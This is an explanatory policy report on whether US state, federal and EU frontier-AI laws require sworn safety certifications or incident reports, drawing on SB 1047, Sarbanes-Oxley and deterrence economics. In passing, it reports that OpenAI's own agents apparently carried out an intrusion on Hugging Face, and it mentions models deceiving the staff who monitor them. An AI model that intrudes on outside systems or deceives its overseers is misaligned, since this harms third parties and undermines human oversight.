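# Sworn certification and incident-reporting deadlines for AI developers

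## What certifications and incident reports are, and which laws require them

A sworn certification is a statement signed under oath or under penalty of perjury, which makes it a crime to sign one knowing it is false. An incident-reporting deadline is the time, often counted in hours, that a company legally has to tell the authorities something has gone wrong. Legislators have long used both in fields such as finance and aviation, where the government needs information held by the companies it regulates. Since 2024 they have begun to write comparable rules for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models with more computing power than a legal threshold, which most American legislative texts set at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those rules set deadlines for incident reports, but none so far appears to require a developer's officer to swear to a safety claim.

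### Why regulators depend on what developers tell them

Suppose a state wants to know whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer trained the model and keeps its weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it does, on its own servers. Its staff choose the tests, run them and read the results, and they see the logs of how the model behaves in use. The company decides how much of this to publish. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's frontier law, SB 53, as a response to this situation. The state trusts the companies, which "hold much of the relevant technical expertise", to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and it gives public bodies the power to check.

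The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the same pattern. It requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which contains the developer's own rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The developer sets the risk thresholds, assesses its model against them, judges whether its safeguards suffice, and publishes summaries of the results. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full text for five years.

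In the findings that open the RAISE Act, legislators acknowledge that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but they object that not all developers provide information that is "consistent and sufficient", and conclude that disclosure has to be mandatory and standardised. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would go further by creating an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and receive an unredacted copy of every publication that a developer had redacted. Developers would still run most of the tests.

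Incidents are even harder to see from outside the company, where nobody is likely to notice that an intruder has copied a model's weights or that a model has deceived the staff who monitor it. Even an attack with an outside victim can be hard to trace to its source. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Rep. Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, seems to have had this intrusion in mind when she said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

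### Attestations, certifications, oaths and incident reports

Statements that reach a government differ in who vouches for them and in the consequences if they are false. A safety attestation is any formal statement by a developer about a model's tests, risks or safeguards. Most are unsigned. For example, a developer might post a report on release day stating that its model stayed below the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. If the statement is false, the company may owe a penalty, but no individual has vouched for it.

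A certification makes a named person answerable for the truth of a statement they sign. For example, a chief safety officer might certify that she has reviewed the published test results and that they are accurate. This is meant to make signers ask more questions before they sign.

In a sworn certification, the officer makes the same statement under oath or opens it with "I declare under penalty of perjury." The officer might certify, for example, that the company has withheld no test result that crossed its threshold. A signer who knowingly lies commits a crime, separate from any penalty the company owes. An honest mistake is not perjury, so the oath affects only signers who know, or can be shown to have known, that the statement is untrue.

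An incident report differs mainly in its timing. The developer chooses when to release a model and publish its claims, but the deadline for a report runs from an event or from when the developer learns of it. For example, a company might tell a regulator on Thursday that its engineers discovered on Monday that an intruder had copied a model's weights. The report can be unsigned, signed or sworn, and a legislature could require an oath even on a report due within three days. Certification guards against false statements, while the deadline guards against late or missing ones.

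Some filings are hard to classify as either certifications or incident reports. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send New York's regulator a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The FRONTIER Act contains much the same duty. The summary is due on a deadline whether or not an incident has occurred, and it is an attestation that the public never sees.

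### The laws and bills

SB 53 is the oldest of the American frontier laws. The newest is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can meet them. The table also includes two federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and an incident-reporting bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

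| Text | Who it covers | Legal status | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million annual revenue | Law, in force | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two thresholds | Law, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above a computing threshold; more duties above $500 million annual revenue | Law, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
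| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties for models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Law, in force; the Code is voluntary | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties at two higher levels of revenue and AI spending | House bill, in committee | Main duties one year after enactment |
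| AI Incident Reporting Act (Rep. Moran) | AI developers | Bill, not enacted | None |

The state laws sort developers by revenue alone. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending, and a very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The difference matters for laboratories that raise and spend a great deal before they sell much. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be large under the federal bill but not in New York, while one with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over the same period would be large only in New York.

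In New York, even frontier developers below the higher thresholds must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents, which each law defines. The RAISE Act's section on violations lets the attorney general seek civil penalties for a missed report or a false statement, but only from large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have to report incidents but would face no civil penalty under that section if it didn't. Under the federal bill, any frontier developer that broke the bill's reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each further day counting as a new violation.

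Computing thresholds also become outdated, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. This is a reason to lower the thresholds over time. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary consider these efficiency gains, but would let that official only raise the thresholds. A dangerous model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would stay outside the law until Congress changed it.

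### No oath so far

Of the texts in the table, only SB 53 and the EU AI Act are already binding, and neither requires a sworn certification of a frontier model's safety. The New York and Illinois laws, which are about to take effect, are similar. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable at the time, and both impose the civil penalty on the company.

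The FRONTIER Act comes closer, but it requires signatures from outsiders. A large developer's lead auditor would certify the results of the yearly audit. Very large developers would also have an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside body whose lead partner would certify, among other things, that its report is accurate and omits nothing material. Neither would be under oath, and the bill's reporting rules don't require any executive of the developer to sign anything. The bill does provide for up to ten years in prison, but for wilfully violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model.

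A large developer may not operate without filing a disclosure statement, which New York, Illinois and the federal bill each call for. In New York, the statement must give the company's names, addresses, larger owners and points of contact. The federal bill would fine a developer $10,000 a day for submitting false information in the statement, and Illinois can fine one up to $1,000 a day for failing to correct it. The required contents cover the company's identity but not the safety of its models. New York's regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, may prescribe the form of the statement and ask for more information, so it could perhaps require a signature by rule. Requiring an oath would be a bolder step, as the Act does not mention one.

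### Whether a federal law will replace the state ones

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. A state could still apply its general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set terms for its own purchases. Illinois's whistleblower protections might also survive, since they fall outside the three restricted areas.

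The bill does not define "new," so a state could argue that a statute already on its books imposes nothing new. The sponsors plainly mean the clause to cover existing statutes. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. If courts agreed with the sponsors, the federal bill would replace the main provisions of all three.

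The bill might block state rules before much of the federal system that would replace them is running. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would presumably bind the states from the day of enactment. California could not enforce its rules from then on, but large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to open a channel for incident reports.

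Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, but there has been some confusion about the length of its ban. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, objected at a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Three years was the term in the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft that was later split into separate bills. That draft would have barred state laws on how developers build models in general, while Section 9 is narrower.

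Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. He hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The hearing seems not to have happened, since Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which covers the bill's progress as of 29 November, does not mention one. It does report that on 19 November Trahan released a new summary that turns the clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes when Politico reported on them, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

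The November 2026 elections make Trahan's version the more likely starting point. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, reports that Democrats won both chambers and that Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the bill. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

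With a floor, someone would have to decide which law is more protective. That can be hard, since New York's law and the federal bill have different coverage thresholds, and each covers companies that the other doesn't. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one national standard and warns that conflicting state rules burden small firms most. His argument is stronger for AI law in general than for these statutes, which closely resemble one another and reserve their heaviest duties for large companies. To limit duplicate incident reporting, New York lets its regulator designate an equivalent or stricter federal standard. A developer that meets that standard also satisfies the state's rule, as long as it sends the state a copy of each report.

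The executive branch has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as pre-empted. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Such pressure may still have an effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and by Elon Musk's company xAI. The frontier laws still stand, and unless Congress or a court intervenes, developers will have to comply with New York's and the first parts of Illinois's from 1 January 2027.

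## What a signed certification says and who answers for it

The California, New York and Illinois laws penalise large developers that make false statements about the risks of their models, but none of them requires an officer of the company to sign those statements. How much a signature would add depends on five elements of the certification: who signs, what the signer asserts, the date as of which it must be true, the knowledge standard (what the signer must have known or intended for a falsehood to be punishable) and the sanction. A weak choice on one can make the others ineffective. For example, even if the law punished a knowingly false certification with twenty years in prison, a chief executive who certified only that her company takes safety seriously would run no risk, because no prosecutor could prove that statement false.

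### What executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

The best-known American certification comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. The chief executive has the power to hold back a bad report, and the chief financial officer works most closely with the numbers. An AI law could require certification from the chief executive and the head of safety testing for the same reason.

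The two officers state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out no material fact whose absence would make it misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. They also state that the accounts fairly present the company's condition.

Certifying only "based on their knowledge" could encourage officers to stay ignorant, but section 302 also requires them to take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures that bring important information to them. They must certify that they have recently evaluated whether those controls work, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness and any fraud by managers, however small. An executive whose staff hide bad news from her can still truthfully say that she knew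 of none, but she will find it harder to say truthfully that she checked whether it could reach her.

Financial accounts cover a period that has ended, such as the quarter to 31 March, so the signers know which events they are vouching for. A statement about an AI model has no natural closing date, because the developer may change the model or its safeguards a week after an officer signs. A certification therefore has to specify the model version and the date it applies to.

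The SEC, the federal securities regulator, enforces section 302 through civil suits, in which it can seek fines and ask a court to bar an executive from running a listed company. Section 906 adds a second, shorter certification with criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer acted wilfully, which roughly means intending to break the law, the limits rise to twenty years and $5 million.

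### Lying to the government without an oath

Putting a statement under oath takes little effort. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1746, lets a written declaration replace a sworn affidavit in most federal matters, so the signer doesn't need a notary. The signer dates the document and declares "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct". Anyone who wilfully states something material that they do not believe commits perjury and faces up to five years in prison.

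Lying to the federal government is often a crime even without those words. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction faces the same five-year maximum, whether or not they swore to it. So an oath on a filing with a federal agency barely changes the maximum sentence. Its main effect is to warn a named person, who can't easily claim later that she took the form for routine paperwork.

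The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, does not require an oath on incident reports or quarterly risk summaries, but an employee who knowingly lied in one could still go to prison under section 1001. It is less clear whether section 1001 covers a safety report on a developer's own website, although the lie does not have to be told directly to the government.

Reports under the state laws go to state offices, which section 1001 generally does not cover, but states have their own offences. New York, for instance, makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information. A developer's employee who submitted invented test results to the state's new AI office could be prosecuted under that older law, even though the RAISE Act provides only for civil penalties.

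### How the person at the top comes to know

Chief executives of large companies cannot check the accounts themselves, so many of them collect sub-certifications from their subordinates before signing, although Sarbanes-Oxley does not require this. Typically, the finance department sends a form each quarter to the head of every division and to the accountants who close its books. Each of them signs that the division's figures are complete, that its controls worked and that they know of no fraud, or writes down the exceptions. A committee of lawyers, accountants and managers reviews the exceptions and decides which belong in the public report before the chief executive signs.

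A frontier developer could build a similar chain. The head of biological testing would certify that the results file includes every run, and the head of security would certify that the access logs show no unexplained copying of the model's weights. The engineer in charge of the release would certify that the version the company tested is the one customers will get, because a company may keep training a model or adjust its safeguards between the tests and the release.

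Sub-certifications can also protect a chief executive who is at fault, because a full set of clean forms helps her show good faith even if everyone at the company knew that she did not welcome exceptions. And since each subordinate vouches only for their own part, a danger that arises from two parts together may not appear on any form. One advantage is that a refusal to sign leaves a written record. If the head of biological testing returns her form unsigned and the company releases the model anyway, an investigator will know to interview her first.

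The state laws don't require subordinates to certify anything, but they already require some of the internal structure that such a chain needs. SB 53 and its counterparts require large developers to describe the governance practices that ensure they follow their own frameworks. In Illinois, from 2028, a large developer's outside auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has named senior staff with real authority to carry out the framework.

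### California's attempt to require an oath

In 2024 California's legislature came close to requiring a sworn certification. SB 1047, a bill from state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, and file certifications with a new agency, the Frontier Model Division.

The oath and the officer's signature were originally required on different documents. The 8 April draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could show before training that a model would be safe. The developer had to certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury, but the draft did not require a particular officer to sign. For other covered models, the chief technology officer or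 someone more senior had to sign an annual certification of compliance, but not under oath.

By 5 June, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had extended the oath. The officer had to sign the annual certification under penalty of perjury, so a chief technology officer would have sworn each year that her company had complied with the whole section on safety duties. She would also have had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, report the outcome of testing, and assess the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent harm. A further certification, due around the time of a model's release, also had to be made under penalty of perjury.

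Some of this was easy to swear to, since an officer could watch a shutdown drill and then certify that the shutdown works. But the same section barred developers from training or releasing a model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, and required them to take any other reasonably necessary measures. An officer who swore to compliance would also have sworn to judgments about which risks were unreasonable and which measures were reasonably necessary.

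The certification before training was harder still, because the model did not yet exist. The April draft required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. The June draft lowered this to "reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It kept a rule that a developer that made an honest error would count as having complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

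The June draft also treated a developer's judgment as unreasonable if the developer overlooked a risk, or a weakness in the tests, that another developer of a comparable model or the National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified by the time of release. A court could have asked what other experts had found by that date and whether the developer had taken it into account, without having to decide how dangerous the model was.

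The perjury clause became one of the bill's most disputed features. The startup investor Y Combinator and a group of founders warned in a public letter that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their models. Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so a developer that tested honestly and was wrong would not have committed a crime.

Wiener had the stronger argument, but cautious officers had some reason to worry. California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. A sincere belief is still a defence, but an officer who signed without knowing either way could have faced legal trouble, and the certification included forecasts that nobody could know to be true. This was a reason to narrow what officers had to swear to, but it did not require dropping the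 oath.

On 15 August 2024 Wiener announced amendments that replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties and removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. He maintained that opponents had misrepresented the clause, but argued that civil penalties were enough to deter companies from lying to the government. The final bill still required an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, but no longer under penalty of perjury.

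Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, so even the unsworn signature never became law. He seems to have objected to the bill for other reasons. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, quotes the veto message, in which Newsom insisted that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". In that passage he complained that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

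### The false-statement rules that replaced it

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did not require the officer's signature and instead prohibited the company from making false statements. Legislators softened this rule too. The committee's summary of the July 2025 version lists no exception for honest mistakes, and the penalty amount was still blank. By September, amendments had exempted honest and reasonable statements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

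As enacted, California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks of their models or about how they manage those risks (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA legal database, 2025). Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

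The New York State Legislature used the same words in the RAISE Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also used them in the version that passed its first chamber. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that the signed law kept the ban and the exception. The table compares these rules with SB 1047's sworn certification and two rules in the federal bill.

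| Text | Who answers | Statements covered | When a falsehood is punishable | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | The officer who signs, and the developer | Annual certification of compliance | Perjury: the signer knew it was false | Prison for the officer; for the developer, 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | Any statement about catastrophic risk or the developer's framework | Material, and not both honest and reasonable | $1 million per violation |
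| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Same as California | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, transparency reports | Frontier developers | Required contents of the report | The developer knew it was inaccurate or gave a false impression | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, post-assessment reports | Very large developers | The developer's report on an outside assessment | Material, with no mention of knowledge | $1 million per violation per day |

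It is easier to violate the state rules than to commit perjury. Suppose a chief executive tells a conference that her company's new model could not help anyone build a biological weapon. She believes it, but she has never opened the test report, which describes several worrying results. Even under oath, her statement would not be perjury, because she believes it. Under the state laws, the statement is honest but probably not reasonable, so the exception would not protect the company.

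The consequences would be much milder, though. She would pay nothing herself, and the company would owe at most $1 million for a first violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer, that is 0.2 percent of revenue. SB 1047 applied only to models whose computing power cost more than $100 million, so its limit for a first violation would have been above $10 million.

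Attorneys general will also need a way to learn that a statement is false, most likely from an employee. California and Illinois protect staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, which would include a false safety claim. New York's RAISE Act has no such section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report that their employer is breaking the law.

A rule that covers every public statement may also make companies say less. One objection raised in a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was that any risk of making a "materially false or misleading" statement gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. A company may be safest saying nothing about it in interviews and blog posts, especially if its views differ from prevailing opinion.

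This is a reasonable worry about voluntary speech, since a researcher who wants to write frankly about a model's dangers may now need a lawyer's approval first. It applies less to formal disclosures, because a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. The good-faith exception should also protect a researcher who gives an honest and well-founded warning that turns out to be wrong.

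### The narrower federal rule

The FRONTIER Act would avoid most of that problem because section 4(e) covers only the transparency report that a developer publishes with a new or substantially modified model. In that report, a developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any of the required subjects, which include the results of its risk assessments. The section would not cover a false claim in an interview, a blog post or the developer's framework.

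The section also contains the states' exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception seems to add little, since a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can rarely be making it in good faith. The drafters may have copied it from the state laws after adding the word "knowingly". Because of that word, if the careless chief executive's claim appeared in a transparency report, the company could owe a penalty under state law but not under section 4(e), unless someone could show that the company knew the claim was inaccurate.

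If section 9 of the bill displaced the state rules, as its sponsors intend, no frontier-AI law would punish the careless claim. Prosecutors and regulators could still use general fraud, securities and consumer-protection law, but those laws mostly protect people who buy something, such as shares or a subscription. The people most at risk from a catastrophe may have bought nothing from the developer.

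The bill is strictest about the report that a very large developer must send the Under Secretary within 30 days of being assessed by an independent verification organisation. The report must include a summary of the main findings, and any material misrepresentation or omission in it can bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill mentions neither knowledge nor good faith here, so an honest but serious mistake might be enough. Yet a lie would be easiest to catch in this report, because the organisation must send its full assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

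### Statements that can be proved false

Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would have a developer file a certification with the state's attorney general that it has entered into an agreement that meets the bill's requirements. Making a materially false statement in the certification, or omitting a material fact, would violate the Act. This rule would be much easier to enforce than one about safety claims, because the attorney general can ask to see the agreement.

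A developer might instead certify that "This model poses no catastrophic risk." Under the state laws, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material", so the statement amounts to a judgment about what a developer could have foreseen and how much that risk matters. A disaster a year later would not prove that anyone could have foreseen it on the day of signing, and ten years without one would not prove the statement true. A prosecutor would have to show that the signer did not believe the statement, which usually takes a private message or a witness.

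A better certification would break the sentence into facts. An officer might sign these three statements instead:

- "Between 2 and 20 March 2027 we ran the fourteen tests listed in Annex A on the version we are releasing, and Annex A gives the result of every run."
- "No result in Annex A reached the threshold for biological risk in section 4 of our published framework."
- "As of noon on 1 April 2027, nobody on the testing or security teams had told the release committee in writing that the safeguards were inadequate, except in the two memos in Annex B."

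An investigator could disprove the claim about the tests by finding a discarded run in the computer logs, check the claim about the threshold by comparing two numbers, and disprove the claim about warnings with a single email. It would also be easier to prove what the signer knew. If a third memo was in her inbox on 31 March, she would struggle to argue that the future was uncertain.

All three statements could still be true of a dangerous model. The fourteen tests might be too easy, or the company might have set its threshold too high. So a regulator has good reason to want the officer's overall judgment as well, even though it is harder to punish the officer if that judgment is wrong.

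Courts have some ways to police opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, a company had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. By the same reasoning, an officer who writes "we believe the model is safe" without mentioning that her own biologists disagreed might be making a misleading statement. The state AI laws prohibit misleading statements, but no court has yet had to decide whether those laws follow *Omnicare*.

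Perjury law is less flexible, because a literally true answer is not perjury even if the speaker means it to mislead. The Supreme Court held this in *Bronston* (1973). A lawyer had asked a film producer, who was under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true, but he did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Court threw out his conviction and said it was the questioner's job to press for a direct answer.

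Nobody can ask follow-up questions about a written certification as it is being signed, so its drafters have to word it to rule out answers that are true but misleading. "Every run" is a better phrase than "our test results," which could leave some runs out. A legislature could reserve the oath for precise facts of this kind and leave the officer's overall judgment of risk to the civil rules, which also cover true but misleading statements.

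## Whether penalties for false statements make safety claims more accurate

Precise wording makes a false certification easier to prove, but a company may still sign one if the lie is worth more than the likely punishment. Economists analyse this choice with a model from Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. In its simplest form, a false statement pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain from the lie, p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish it, and F is the penalty. A heavy penalty does little if detection is very unlikely, and certain detection does little if the penalty is small.

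### When a false statement pays

Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue (revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). A developer with that revenue would take in about $178 million a day. It would take about eight minutes to earn $1 million, the most it could owe for a first false statement under the California, New York or Illinois law.

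Suppose a false claim about a test lets this developer release a model one day early, and selling the model raises the developer's revenue by a tenth. The lie brings in an extra $17.8 million, less the cost of running the model. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of punishment is one in four, the expected fine is $250,000. A fine of that size would not deter the lie even if punishment were certain. At one-in-four odds, only a fine above about $71 million would cancel the gain.

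The FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day would work better against a lie that brings a one-off gain. If the false statement stood for 300 days, the fine could reach $300 million. With a one-in-four chance of being fined, the developer would face an expected fine of up to $75 million, well above a one-off gain of $17.8 million. But the gain may also grow every day. If an honest test result would have kept the model off the market, the developer gains $17.8 million for each day of sales, against an expected fine of at most $250,000 a day.

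For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, however, a tenth of revenue is about $137,000 a day, which is less than the expected daily fine. So a flat daily fine could deter the smallest of the large developers but have little effect on the biggest.

Tying the fine to revenue avoids this problem. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include supplying misleading information. For the developer with $65 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $1.95 billion. If the chance of being fined that amount is one in four, the expected fine is about $490 million, which would offset roughly four weeks of the extra sales.

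These calculations leave out some of the harm a company risks by lying about safety. It may lose customers and staff, and an attorney general may find several violations in one document. On the other hand, the assumed one-in-four chance may be far too high for a lie that only an insider could expose.

A penalty on the signer changes the calculation because she receives only a small part of the company's gain. Suppose she is a chief executive who will get a $2 million bonus if the model ships on time. A personal fine of $1 million, again with a one-in-four chance of being imposed, costs her an expected $250,000, so she still gains by lying, and the company may find a way to reimburse her. But nobody can serve a prison sentence for her. If she would give up $20 million to stay out of prison, the same chance of a prison sentence has an expected cost of $5 million, and she is better off telling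 the truth.

That figure assumes that prosecutors can convict her whenever the lie is discovered, but they must also prove that she knew the statement was false. If they can do that in only one case out of five, her chance of prison falls from 25 percent to 5 percent and the expected cost falls to $1 million, which makes lying profitable again.

### Why a signer may prefer not to know

An officer can lower her risk of conviction by learning less about the model. Suppose the head of testing proposes a further two-week test, and the chief executive thinks there is a 30 percent chance it will show the model crossing the company's threshold for biological risk. If the chief executive approves the test and the model crosses the threshold, she has to delay the release or lie. If she postpones the test until after the release, she can truthfully sign a statement that she knows of no result above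 the threshold.

A law that punishes only "knowing" falsehoods can make safety claims less informative, because test results then create legal risk for the person who has to sign, which gives her a reason to order fewer tests. She doesn't have to be especially dishonest to do this, since there are always more tests than time and she can tell herself that a particular test can wait.

Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if she believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A chief executive who thought there was a 30 percent chance that a safety claim was false might not meet the first condition.

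The trial of Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, shows how hard it can be to prove what a chief executive knew. He was the first chief executive charged under the certification rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy said they had hidden the fraud from him, and in June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him on every count. In a later civil suit, shareholders only had to show that he had more likely than not taken part in the fraud. A state judge concluded in 2009 that he had, and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

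The certification may have had an effect inside HealthSouth despite the acquittal. Weston Smith, one of the five finance chiefs, has said that he at first refused to sign in August 2002. He then signed, but went to prosecutors the following spring.

A duty to inquire deals with ignorance more directly. It requires the signer to carry out certain checks before signing, so skipping them is a violation whatever she believed. New York's Department of Financial Services imposes such a duty on the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses. Each April they must certify that they complied with its cybersecurity regulation during the previous year, or acknowledge that they did not. *You've Got Mail*, a note on the rules by the law firm Paul Hastings, quotes the regulation as requiring that the certification rest on "data and documentation sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate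 such material compliance". The firm must keep those documents for five years. If it has none to show an investigator, it has broken the rule, even if its chief executive sincerely believed that it had complied.

The state AI laws give companies a weaker incentive to check their claims, but still some, because an honest but careless claim can bring a fine. The FRONTIER Act's "knowing" standard for transparency reports gives companies even less reason to check.

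A duty to inquire would be harder to write for AI than for cybersecurity. New York's cybersecurity regulation names particular controls that a firm either has or lacks, but there is no agreed list of tests that would show a developer has looked hard enough for dangerous capabilities. A legislature could still require some basic steps. For example, the officer might have to ask every testing team in writing whether it has unreported results, and record her reasons for postponing any test the head of testing had recommended.

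### How New York enforces its cybersecurity certifications

New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation may be the closest existing model for an annual AI safety certification. Under it, companies certify their own technical safeguards, which the regulator seldom sees directly. The RAISE Act also places the state's new AI office in the department that enforces this regulation.

The department has punished companies for inaccurate certifications. Healthplex, a dental-benefits company, paid $2 million, partly for improper certifications for the years 2018 to 2021, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The company had certified on time every year, but according to the National Law Review, it had no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for people connecting to its network from outside. It also took more than four months to report a security breach, though the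 deadline was 72 hours.

In an earlier case, from March 2021, the mortgage lender Residential Mortgage Services paid a $1.5 million penalty. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* (2021) treats the case as a warning to companies whose self-certifications lack substance. In both cases the company paid, so an executive who signs for such a company has less to fear than one who signs under Sarbanes-Oxley.

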